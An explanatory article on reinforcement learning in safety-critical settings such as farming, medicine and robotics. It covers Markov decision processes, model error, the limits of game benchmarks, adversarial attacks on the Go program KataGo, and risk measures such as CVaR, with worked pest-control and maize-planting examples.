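# Why Reinforcement Learning in Medicine, Farming and Robotics Must Guard Against the Worst Case

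## Reinforcement learning and safety-critical decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the results of earlier ones. After each action the program receives a numerical reward, and over time it shifts towards actions that lead to a larger total reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method suitable when the goal is clear but how to reach it is not. In chess, for example, winning is easy to define, but it is hard to choose the right move in each position.

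Doctors, farmers and robotics engineers often know roughly what a good result looks like, and each choice they make changes the choices open to them next. But unlike a lost game of chess, their mistakes can do lasting damage.

### A farm as a decision problem

Marek Petrik, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, teaches the subject with the example of a farmer who has to protect a crop from pests. In the version in *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), the *state* is the number of pests and the weather when the farmer makes a decision. The *action* is which pesticide to apply and how much. The *reward* is the value of the crop minus the cost of the pesticide. An *episode*, or one run of the problem, lasts a year.

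A *transition probability* is the chance that a particular state comes next, given the present state and the action taken. For example, there might be an 80% chance that a heavy infestation becomes a light one by next week if the farmer sprays today. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, together with a discount factor explained below, make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the farm got there. If history matters, the modeller has to include it in the state. Pests that have survived three rounds of the same chemical may be resistant to it, so the state should include a count of past sprayings. The farmer also can't observe the pest population directly and sees only the pests caught in traps.

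Even a toy version of a farming problem is fairly large. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) simulates a farm with 51 levels of pest population and five actions of increasing potency. Each of the 255 pairs of pest level and action has its own set of probabilities for the 51 levels that could follow, which makes about 13,000 probabilities in all. The program had to estimate them from 300 recorded transitions.

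A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. "Use the mildest pesticide whenever the traps hold more than twenty insects, otherwise do nothing" is a policy, if a crude one. The *return* is the total reward collected over one run, with later rewards usually counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Lobo and colleagues set it at 0.9, so a dollar earned ten steps ahead counts for about 35 cents. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The choice of γ matters on a farm because the pesticide costs money today and the saved crop brings in money months later. If γ were zero, only the immediate reward would count, and the best policy would be never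 to spray.

### The standard objective and the Bellman equation

The same policy earns a different return each time it runs, since the weather and the insects vary. The standard objective deals with this by taking the average. It asks for the policy π that maximises the expected return:

maximise over π: E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The symbol E stands for the average over every course the run could take under that policy, each weighted by its probability.

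Trying out all the policies is hopeless. For the 51-state farm, the number of ways to assign one of five actions to each state has 36 digits. The Bellman equation gets around this by breaking the long problem into single steps:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′) }

V(s) is the *value* of state s, the highest expected return obtainable from there onwards. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. Σ adds up the terms for all possible next states s′, and "max over a" picks the action that makes the whole expression largest. The value of a state is therefore the best action's expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow.

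Some invented figures show the equation at work. Suppose that the infestation is heavy and one spraying decision remains before harvest. The harvest will be worth $5,000 if the infestation is light by then and $2,000 if it is still heavy. Spraying costs $200 and brings the pests down with probability 0.8; left alone, they decline with probability 0.1. With γ at 0.9:

- Spraying is worth −200 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 2,000) = $3,760.
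- Waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 2,000) = $2,070.

So the farmer should spray, and the value of the current state is $3,760. That figure is used in the same calculation for the week before, and so on back to the start of the season.

For a problem with no fixed end, a computer can start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, use the result as a better guess and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only solution. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) say this step-by-step structure is much of the reason such problems are tractable.

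Two features of the equation matter to anyone the result could harm. It averages over the possible next states, so a large chance of a decent profit can outweigh a small chance of ruin. It also takes the probabilities P as given, but on a real farm somebody had to estimate them.

### Chance variation and model error

Petrik sorts the farmer's uncertainty accordingly. The weather is a source of *chance variation*, because even a farmer who knew the exact odds of hail could not know whether it will hail this July. (The technical literature calls this aleatoric or aleatory uncertainty.) The farmer also does not know how strongly the local pests respond to a chemical, and the assumed response may differ from the true one. That difference is *model error*, and uncertainty about its size is epistemic uncertainty. The usual test for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty, which Rigter (2023)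 applies in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, is whether more data would help. The farmer could learn about the pesticide from trial plots, but not whether it will hail this July.

An error in the model can lead to the wrong decision without showing up in the calculation. Suppose the pests in the example above have become resistant, and spraying works with probability 0.15 instead of 0.8. Spraying is then worth $2,005, a little less than waiting, but a program that still uses the old figure will keep recommending it and predicting $3,760. According to Benyamine and colleagues, it is well documented that a policy's performance may deteriorate severely when the transition probabilities are wrong.

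Rigter points out that chance variation averages out when a policy runs many times. A company with a hundred scattered farms can largely ignore one hailstorm, but a family with one farm gets perhaps forty seasons in a working life, and a single bad one may force it to stop farming. Model error does not average out for either of them. If every farm in the company uses the same policy and the pesticide does not work, all hundred lose money that year and again the next.

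Chance variation and model error therefore need different remedies. To handle chance variation, the designer can change the objective to penalise a wide spread of outcomes, accepting a somewhat lower average in exchange. To handle model error, the designer can gather more data or look for a policy that does tolerably well under every model that is plausible given the data. Neither remedy can replace the other. As Rigter notes, the usual method of guarding against model error still averages over chance within each model, so it gives no extra weight to a bad season that the model correctly predicts. An objective that penalises spread, meanwhile, will penalise the wrong spread if the model is wrong. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) observed in *RASR* that earlier work had mostly studied the two problems in isolation, and they proposed a single objective that covers both.

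The two are harder to separate in practice than on paper. The odds of hail come from weather records, and if the climate has shifted since, those odds contain model error too. More data does not always remove model error. In the experiment by Lobo and colleagues, the simulated pests followed a logistic growth curve, which levels off as the population fills its habitat, but the model fitted to the data was exponential, which never levels off. More observations would have made the model's estimates more precise without correcting its form.

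### Where a program gets its experience

If the transition probabilities are known, a program can solve the Bellman equation directly, without learning. Reinforcement learning is for the more common case in which they are unknown and the program has to learn from experience. That experience comes from broadly three sources.

A reinforcement learning program can learn by trial in the real world. It acts, observes the result and adjusts. To find out whether an untested action is better, it must sometimes take that action, which researchers call exploration. A common scheme takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability, such as one in ten. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such random exploration can damage the learning system or injure others. On a farm, it would mean choosing about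 one treatment in ten at random and waiting a year to see the full result.

A program can also learn in a simulator, a computer model of the farm, patient or robot in which it can fail any number of times. Rigter writes that reinforcement learning usually requires a simulator because it needs extensive random exploration. But the resulting policy fits the simulator, including its errors. Petrik lists the lack of a reliable simulator among the difficulties of pest control, along with random conditions and delayed rewards.

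The remaining option is *offline reinforcement learning*, the subject of Levine and colleagues' tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The program learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as a hospital's patient files or a farm's spraying log. It tries nothing new while learning, so the learning endangers nobody. But if the farmer never used a certain pesticide on a heavy infestation, the log contains no evidence of how well it would have worked, and the program has to extrapolate.

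### What makes a use safety-critical

Engineers used the term "safety-critical" for dangerous applications long before any of these applications included a learned policy. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* applies the term to systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or environmental damage. *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, adds serious injury and explains that developers of such systems must meet special demands for evidence of reliability before deployment.

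A use of reinforcement learning is *safety-critical* if a single bad run can cause death, injury or a loss that cannot be repaired. The harms that matter most for a learned policy are severe, cannot be undone, and fall on someone who cannot start again. The last two conditions undermine the standard objective of maximizing expected return, which lets good runs offset bad ones. That is reasonable when the same party experiences both, but much less so when one patient dies and another recovers slightly faster.

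A policy that sets drug doses can improve average outcomes on a ward and still poison a patient who clears the drug unusually slowly. A policy that manages a crop can lose a whole harvest, and with it the money for next year's seed. A walking robot that places a foot badly can fall on the person beside it.

Whether an algorithm is safety-critical depends on how it is used; the same pest-control program is harmless while it runs only in a simulator. The term also covers harms that the reward leaves out. If the reward is crop value minus pesticide cost, it doesn't count chemicals that wash into a stream, so a policy could maximise it perfectly and still kill the fish. For this reason, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's definition of safe reinforcement learning also requires a reward that matches the real purpose of the task and a way for people to intervene.

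### Two senses of "worst case"

People who work on safety-critical uses of reinforcement learning often say that a policy should guard against the worst case. García and Fernández distinguish two meanings of "worst case", one based on chance variation and the other on model error.

In one sense, the worst case is bad luck under a correct model, meaning the lowest returns a policy can produce. García and Fernández illustrate this with a small problem devised by Matthias Heger in 1994. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but earns only 44 + 2γ on an unlucky run. The other earns 310 + 2γ every time. The standard objective selects the first policy because its average return is one unit higher, while a worst-case objective selects the second. But a worst-case objective can be useless if applied literally. The worst season on a farm is probably one in which hail destroys the crop whatever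 the farmer sprayed, so all policies do equally badly in it. A common alternative is conditional value at risk, the average return over a stated worst fraction of runs.

In the other sense, the worst case is the least favourable model that the data leave plausible. The designer collects the plausible models into an *ambiguity set* and looks for the policy whose expected return is highest under whichever member of the set suits it least:

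maximise over π: minimum over P in the set: E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The average E is still there. What has changed is that P is no longer a single estimate.

A result about one kind of worst case is easily mistaken for a result about the other. Lobo and colleagues drew 100 plausible models of the pest population from their 300 transitions and computed the policy that was best for the average of those models. It had the highest mean return of the policies they compared, but also a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. Each return in their comparison is an average over chance within one model, so the loss is what the farmer should expect on average if one of the unfavourable models is true, rather than the result of an unlucky season. A farmer who has just lost a crop cannot tell from that loss alone which kind of worst case has occurred. The policy may still be right for next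 year if the loss was bad luck, but if the pests are resistant, repeating it will probably lose the next crop too.

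## What Atari and Go offer that a hospital, farm or factory does not

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are in games. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers built programs that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, and Go and chess better than any human. These programs maximised an average, the standard objective described above. That objective works well in games because they provide conditions that hospitals, farms and factories mostly lack.

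### How much play the game results took

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible joystick action. It outperformed all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. By 2015, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN had beaten earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games. It used the same settings for every game and received only the screen image, the available actions and the score. Agents usually train on 200 million frames per game, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) equates to about 38 days of continuous play.

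*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a professional Go player on a full-sized board. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from 30 million recorded positions, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

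AlphaGo also needed a second network to estimate who was winning. When the researchers trained that network on the human games, it memorised their outcomes, and its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. They solved the problem by having AlphaGo play 30 million more games and taking one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at about 0.23. A hospital whose network memorises its patient records cannot generate new patients to fix the problem.

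*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. It started with the rules and random play, then learned from games against itself, which were generated on 5,000 specialised chips. In Go it overtook an earlier version of AlphaGo after eight hours. Its chess training took about 44 million games in nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). That is more than 1,300 games a second, whereas a farm with one harvest a year would need about 44 million years to complete as many trials.

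### The conditions that games supply

A Go simulator applies the rules of Go, so it always produces the correct result of a move. An Atari emulator is also accurate because it runs the original game. A program learning either game can restart immediately and lose as often as necessary without harming anyone, and it is tested on the same game it trained on. In Go, its input includes the whole board. A single Atari frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, but a few recent frames together usually do.

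Games also come with a score. Atari's is imperfect because, as Machado and colleagues note, a program can sometimes collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human would consider the point of the game. Go's score doesn't have this problem. AlphaGo received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, so the policy with the highest average reward also loses least often. Because no loss is worse than any other, the average can't hide a rare disaster the way it can in a hospital.

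Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, work through examples from healthcare and robotics in which most of these conditions fail. Farming loses them too:

| In Atari and Go | In medicine | In farming | In robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator is exact | No exact model of a patient exists | Crop models approximate soil, weather and pests | Physics simulators approximate friction and contact |
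| Resets are free | A patient cannot go back to before the treatment | Each season inherits the soil and pests of the last | Someone must pick up the robot and perhaps repair it |
| Millions of runs | Limited records; effects can take months to appear | Often one season a year | Real time, on a few costly machines |
| Exploration is harmless | A bad trial can injure a patient | A bad trial can lose the crop | A bad trial can break the robot or hurt someone |
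| The state is fully or nearly visible | Tests and symptoms show part of it | Traps catch a sample of the pests | Sensors may miss wear in motors and joints |
| The score is agreed | Doctors weigh a cure against side effects | Farmers weigh yield against cost and pollution | Operators weigh speed against energy and wear |
| Test and training are identical | New patients differ from past ones | Weather changes and pests become resistant | Two robots of one design differ slightly |

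Lacking one of these conditions makes it harder to do without the others. As Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester pointed out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a program without a simulator has to learn and explore entirely on the real system. Engineers have to keep that exploration cautious, so the data cover very little of what could happen. A Go program can try a terrible move ten thousand times to learn how bad it is, but a program that sets drug doses has to avoid overdoses without ever having caused one.

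### Memorised play and sticky actions

Researchers encountered a mild form of the problem in Atari games. The original console had no source of random numbers. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard research version of the games, each game began in the same state and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

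Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of actions it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

They introduced *sticky actions* to tell memorisation from skill. At each time step, the simulator ignores the program's new action and repeats the previous one with a probability they set at 25%. The chance that ten actions in a row go through as chosen is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game, while a policy that responds to the screen can correct itself.

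Sticky actions cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed little, from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders. Without sticky actions, the Brute had beaten DQN on both games. Varying only the starting position would not have exposed the Brute's weakness, because everything after the start would still have been predictable. Sticky actions have since become a default setting in the research framework *Dopamine*. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that they usually lower scores but do not change the ranking of the two methods it compares.

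Sticky actions add only random variation. DQN was trained and tested with the same 25% stickiness, so its steady scores are no evidence that it could handle a change introduced only after training.

### Atari with a real joystick

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, removed more of the usual conditions. They built a robot that moves an unmodified Atari joystick and pointed a camera at a small screen showing the game. The game kept running while the program chose its action, whereas an ordinary simulator would have waited.

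About 165 milliseconds passed between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick completing the matching action. That is close to a human reaction time, but at 60 frames a second, the game advanced about ten frames in that time. The figure doesn't include the time a neural network needs to choose the action.

The hardware also wore out. Screws worked loose, and the motors' plastic gears failed, so the team switched to metal ones. The robot moved the joystick so abruptly that it wore out, though people use the same model for long periods without trouble. Smoother motor settings fixed this, but a motor that didn't reach its target quickly could then draw so much current that someone had to restart it by hand. The team then added a fixed rule, separate from the learned policy, that continually checks the current and stops the motor when the current exceeds a limit. After these changes,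 the system learned six games in about 145 hours of play without human help.

Javed and colleagues then moved policies with six hours of training to a second robot of the same design. Scores fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The rules, screen and parts list were the same, but slight physical differences between the two robots were enough to spoil the timing.

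When the program kept learning with the second robot, its scores improved in both games the team tried. So adaptation works, but it requires more trial and error after deployment. Those errors lose a few points in Pong, but they could harm a patient if the machine were an insulin pump.

### Nine obstacles and a benchmark

Javed and colleagues measured the delay but did not isolate its effect on the scores. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had done so in simulation, as part of a broader attempt to list what stands between reinforcement learning and real use. They name nine obstacles:

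1. The program must learn on the real system from limited data.
2. Observations, actions or rewards arrive late.
3. The system has very many sensors or possible actions, as in the cooling of a data centre.
4. The policy must never, or only rarely, break certain limits, such as a maximum dose.
5. Part of the state is hidden, or the system changes over time.
6. The objective has several parts, or nobody has specified it well.
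7. The policy must act quickly, in some cases within milliseconds.
8. The program must learn from a fixed log of past decisions.
9. The people in charge must be able to understand the policy. Doctors, for example, need to know what a treatment plan is aiming at in the long run.

The 2020 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues provides a benchmark suite that imitates all of these except the last. Its four simulated tasks are swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot walk. The researchers trained two leading algorithms of the time on each task for 30,000 episodes, with one difficulty added at a time.

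Scores fell considerably as observations or actions were delayed by up to 20 time steps. Delayed rewards mattered less, and on most tasks scores didn't fall much until the lag reached around 100 steps. Sensors that froze or dropped out also reduced performance significantly, but adding irrelevant sensor readings made little difference to final scores on three of the four tasks.

In another experiment, the researchers tested model error by training policies under one set of physical properties and then changing one of them, such as the length of the pole, the length of a thigh or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. They also rewarded the program for staying within safety limits. It then broke the limits less often, but it performed the task badly when they gave the limits too much weight.

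Combining several difficulties made both algorithms fail quickly, even when each difficulty was mild. Both algorithms date from 2018, and newer ones may do better. But the benchmark was also easier than a hospital would be. Each program could still restart freely and had 30,000 harmless episodes to adapt to most of the difficulties, whereas a program in a hospital would face delays and faulty sensors without that practice.

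### Where simulators have worked

Simulators can still be useful outside games. Engineers have trained policies in simulation and then used them on real machines. Javed and colleagues cite aerobatic helicopter flight and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube.

Unlike in games, the simulator in these projects was not exact, and the test differed from the training. Most of the other conditions of games still held. In the simulator, the program could restart at will, run as often as the computers allowed and fail without hurting anyone. The goal was also easy to state, since a cube is either solved or not.

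The tasks themselves had two further advantages. The laws of mechanics are well known, so engineers can build a fairly good simulator from them, and a failed trial on the real machine loses money but doesn't kill anyone. A hand that drops the cube can try again, and even crashing a helicopter with nobody on board is only a financial loss. A drug trial in intensive care has neither advantage. No equations predict a particular patient's response as accurately as mechanics predicts a machine's motion, and a failed trial can kill the patient. A warehouse robot in a fenced area is much closer to the successful cases than a robot that lifts patients out of bed, even if the two have the same arms and motors.

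### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had all the conditions missing from hospitals, farms and factories. If those conditions were the whole explanation, it should be hard to beat. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself, and its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor.

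Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network but could not inspect its weights.

Training their first attack took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no look-ahead search. The researchers blocked this attack with a simple rule about passing, then trained a second one using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The second attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it.

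The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on high-end home equipment, the attack won 72% of 50 games. The attacking program is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the program's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

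KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A doctor who relied on a program's stated confidence to decide when to overrule it could be misled in the same way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that self-play is the cause. Playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies those copies never use. In the previous section's terms, KataGo trained with the exact rules but only one model of its opponent, and Wang and colleagues found a much less favourable opponent.

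### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack further against the repaired program, and the new version won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. Against KataGo's network from December 2023, an attack trained with 6% as much computation as the network won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The attack used a new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo's developer added examples of this trick and of newer ring attacks to the network's training. Another version of the ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when KataGo examined 65,536 positions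 per move.

In the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attack and then training a new attack against the result. The last attacker had used about a quarter as much computation as the defender, but it still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached the level of top human players, but a ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

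The defences did make attacks harder. One new attack on the program from the arms race won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

One suggestion is to train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program. Evidence from another two-player game is mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), such training made policies harder to exploit, but an opponent trained to exploit them eventually beat every one of them more than half the time. Ordinary matches between programs also don't show which is more robust. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents for a digital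 card game were nearly equal when they played each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each had only one test run.

Nobody trains a disease to defeat a treatment policy, so the win rates from Go do not estimate how often a medical policy would fail. Pests are more like an opponent, because the ones that survive a pesticide pass on their resistance. But even without an opponent, an unusual patient or a freak season can expose a policy's blind spot by accident. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited its weakness before a deliberate search revealed it.

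## Why a good average can hide disastrous outcomes

A policy's distribution of returns consists of every return it might earn and the probability of each. The standard objective reduces this distribution to its average. Petrik's lectures compare three pest-control policies that each earn an average of $1,000 a season. Under one, most seasons end near that figure. Under the other two, profits vary far more, and some seasons end in losses of over $10,000. The standard objective ranks all three equally. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) points out that a strategy that maximises the average may accept any amount of risk for a minimal gain.

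### Four measures of risk

Take two invented policies for the same farm:

| Season | Chance | Profit, careful policy | Profit, bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Poor | 8% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Disastrous | 2% | $0 | −$90,000 |

Both policies average $18,400. The bold policy does better in nine seasons out of ten, but over a working life of forty seasons it has a 55% chance of losing $90,000 at least once.

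Variance would distinguish the two, but it also penalises unusually good seasons. A *risk measure* is a number that replaces the average and gives more weight to bad outcomes. In the versions used here, higher values are better.

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the largest return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. At the 5% level it is $5,000 for both policies, since each has a 98% chance of earning at least that much and only a 90% chance of earning more. VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so the bold policy's VaR would still be $5,000 if its worst loss were $90 million.

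*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of runs, does count such losses. The general formula, which Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, also use, is:

CVaR_α(X) = maximum over z of { z − (1/α) × E[max(z − X, 0)] }

X is the return, z is a trial threshold, and the E term is the average amount by which the return falls short of z. For the bold policy, the best threshold is $5,000. The return falls $95,000 short of this in 2% of seasons, so the shortfall averages $1,900 across all seasons and the CVaR is 5,000 − 1,900/0.05 = −$33,000. The careful policy's CVaR is $3,000.

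Textbooks often describe CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. Petrik warns that this shortcut is wrong for discrete outcomes. In the example, it would include every poor season and so average over the worst 10% of seasons instead of the worst 5%. The bold policy would then appear to lose $14,000 instead of $33,000.

The level α ranges from 0, where CVaR is the worst possible return, to 1, where it is the ordinary mean (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025). At any level below 1, CVaR ignores how good the runs above the cut-off are. Within the tail, it counts only the average, so one ruinous season can lower CVaR as much as several bad ones. CVaR also equals a worst-case average over altered probabilities, which connects it to the robust policies discussed later.

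The *entropic risk measure* (ERM) has no cut-off:

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) × log E[exp(−βX)]

The exponential makes large losses count far more than large gains, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. For small β the result is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, according to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. *Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) goes back to a level α by searching over β:

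EVaR_α(X) = maximum over β > 0 of { ERM_β(X) + (1/β) × log α }

Here are all four measures for the two farm policies, with profits for ERM counted in thousands of dollars:

| Measure | Careful policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $18,400 | $18,400 |
| VaR, 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| CVaR, 5% | $3,000 | −$33,000 |
| EVaR, 5% | about $1,300 | about −$75,000 |
| ERM, β = 0.05 | about $17,700 | about −$15,400 |

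At the same level, VaR is never lower than CVaR, and CVaR is never lower than EVaR. EVaR is therefore the most cautious of the three, but it isn't the average of any group of seasons a farmer could identify. ERM has no fixed place in the order because β is not a share of seasons.

CVaR and EVaR are *coherent*, meaning they satisfy a set of basic consistency rules. One rule is that doubling every return doubles the measure, which ERM does not satisfy. Another is that combining two ventures never looks riskier than holding them separately, which VaR can violate.

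### When to plant maize

Baudry and colleagues applied CVaR to the choice of a planting date for maize without irrigation. They used DSSAT, a crop simulator with more than 30 years of development behind it, and gave it shallow, sandy soil that holds little water, to represent the conditions that smallholders face in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. Each simulated season started from the same field conditions. The simulator then generated random daily weather based on historical records and calculated the yield at harvest. The researchers simulated a million seasons for each of four dates:

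| Planting day | Worst 5% of seasons | Worst 20% | Worst 80% | All seasons (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 448 | 2,238 | 3,016 |
| 72 | 46 | 627 | 2,570 | 3,273 |
| 87 | 287 | 1,059 | 3,074 | **3,629** |
| 102 | **538** | **1,515** | **3,120** | 3,586 |

The figures are average yields in kilograms per hectare, and bold type marks the best date in each column. Day 87 has the highest mean, but only by 43 kg, or 1.2%. In the worst 5% of seasons, day 102 yields almost twice as much as day 87.

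The table also shows that day 87 gains its small advantage in ordinary and good years, when a household is least likely to go hungry. When each date's seasons are ranked from worst to best, day 102 is 456 kg ahead in the worst fifth, while day 87 is about 90 kg ahead in the middle three-fifths and about 400 kg ahead in the best fifth.

Baudry and colleagues suggest a level of 20% or lower for a smallholder who eats the crop, and 80% for a farmer who sells it and can take more risk. Planting on day 102 is best at both levels. The best day changes to 87 somewhere between 80% and 100%, so only a grower who is nearly indifferent to risk, such as a company with cash reserves, should choose day 87, even if its field is identical to a subsistence farmer's.

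The researchers then added three later dates in a further experiment. Day 147 was now best in every column, with 1,122 kg in the worst 5% of seasons and a mean of 4,112 kg. Average yield and protection had conflicted only because the first list of dates was short, so it is worth looking for more options before giving up any average yield for safety.

A farmer with forty years of records has only two seasons in the worst 5%, so an estimate of CVaR at that level uses only two harvests. Baudry and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns the best planting date by trial. For each date, it gives past yields random weights and calculates the weighted CVaR, then plants on the date with the highest result. Over 10,000 simulated seasons at the 5% level, the CVaR of its chosen dates was on average 19 kg below that of the best date. For an older method, the gap was 313 kg. Both figures depend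 on how accurately the simulator models the field.

### Why CVaR is hard to plan with

Choosing a planting date is a single decision, but a spraying plan or a course of treatment is a sequence of decisions. The Bellman equation can break such a sequence into steps because of the *tower property* of averages, E[X] = E[E[X | Y]]. For example, a season's average profit can be calculated by finding the average profit for each way June could turn out, then averaging those figures, weighted by how likely each one is.

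CVaR lacks this property. Suppose a farm sells two crops a year, and each independently earns either nothing or $10,000 with equal chance. The year's total is $0 with probability 25%, $10,000 with probability 50% and $20,000 with probability 25%. The worst half of years therefore averages $5,000, which is the CVaR at the 50% level. Calculating it one crop at a time gives $0 instead, because the worst half of outcomes for each crop is $0, whatever the other crop earned.

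That stage-by-stage calculation is called *nested CVaR*. It is popular because it fits into a Bellman equation, with CVaR in place of the average over next states:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × CVaR_α(V(s′)) }

A computer can solve this about as easily as the ordinary equation. But nested CVaR assumes bad luck at every step, which seldom happens in real runs. For a total of five independent, normally distributed rewards with mean zero, nested CVaR is √5, or about 2.2, times as pessimistic as the true CVaR. It also depends on when outcomes become known. If the farm in the example received both payments as a lump sum with the same odds, its nested CVaR would be $5,000 instead of $0.

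This pessimism can make a policy perform worse in the bad outcomes it is meant to guard against. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) compared methods on five small test problems, including machine replacement and stock management. On all five, a policy that ignored risk had a better average in its worst 10% of runs than the policy that optimised nested CVaR. On one stock problem, these averages were 52.3 and 0 respectively.

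### Past losses change the best action

Optimising the true CVaR of the whole run requires a policy with memory, because only the shortfall below the threshold z counts in the CVaR formula, and the remaining shortfall depends on what the farm has already earned.

For example, suppose the threshold is $5,000 and the farmer has one decision left, between a safe action that adds $1,000 and a risky one that adds $8,000 or loses $2,000 with equal chance. If the farm has made $2,000 so far, the safe action leaves it $2,000 short and the risky one $2,500 short on average, so safe is better. If the farm has lost $10,000 so far, the safe action leaves it $14,000 short and the risky one $12,000 short on average, so risky is better. The better action can differ in this way even when the pests and the weather are the same. A policy that optimises CVaR can therefore gamble after heavy losses, which may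 surprise people who chose CVaR because they wanted a cautious policy.

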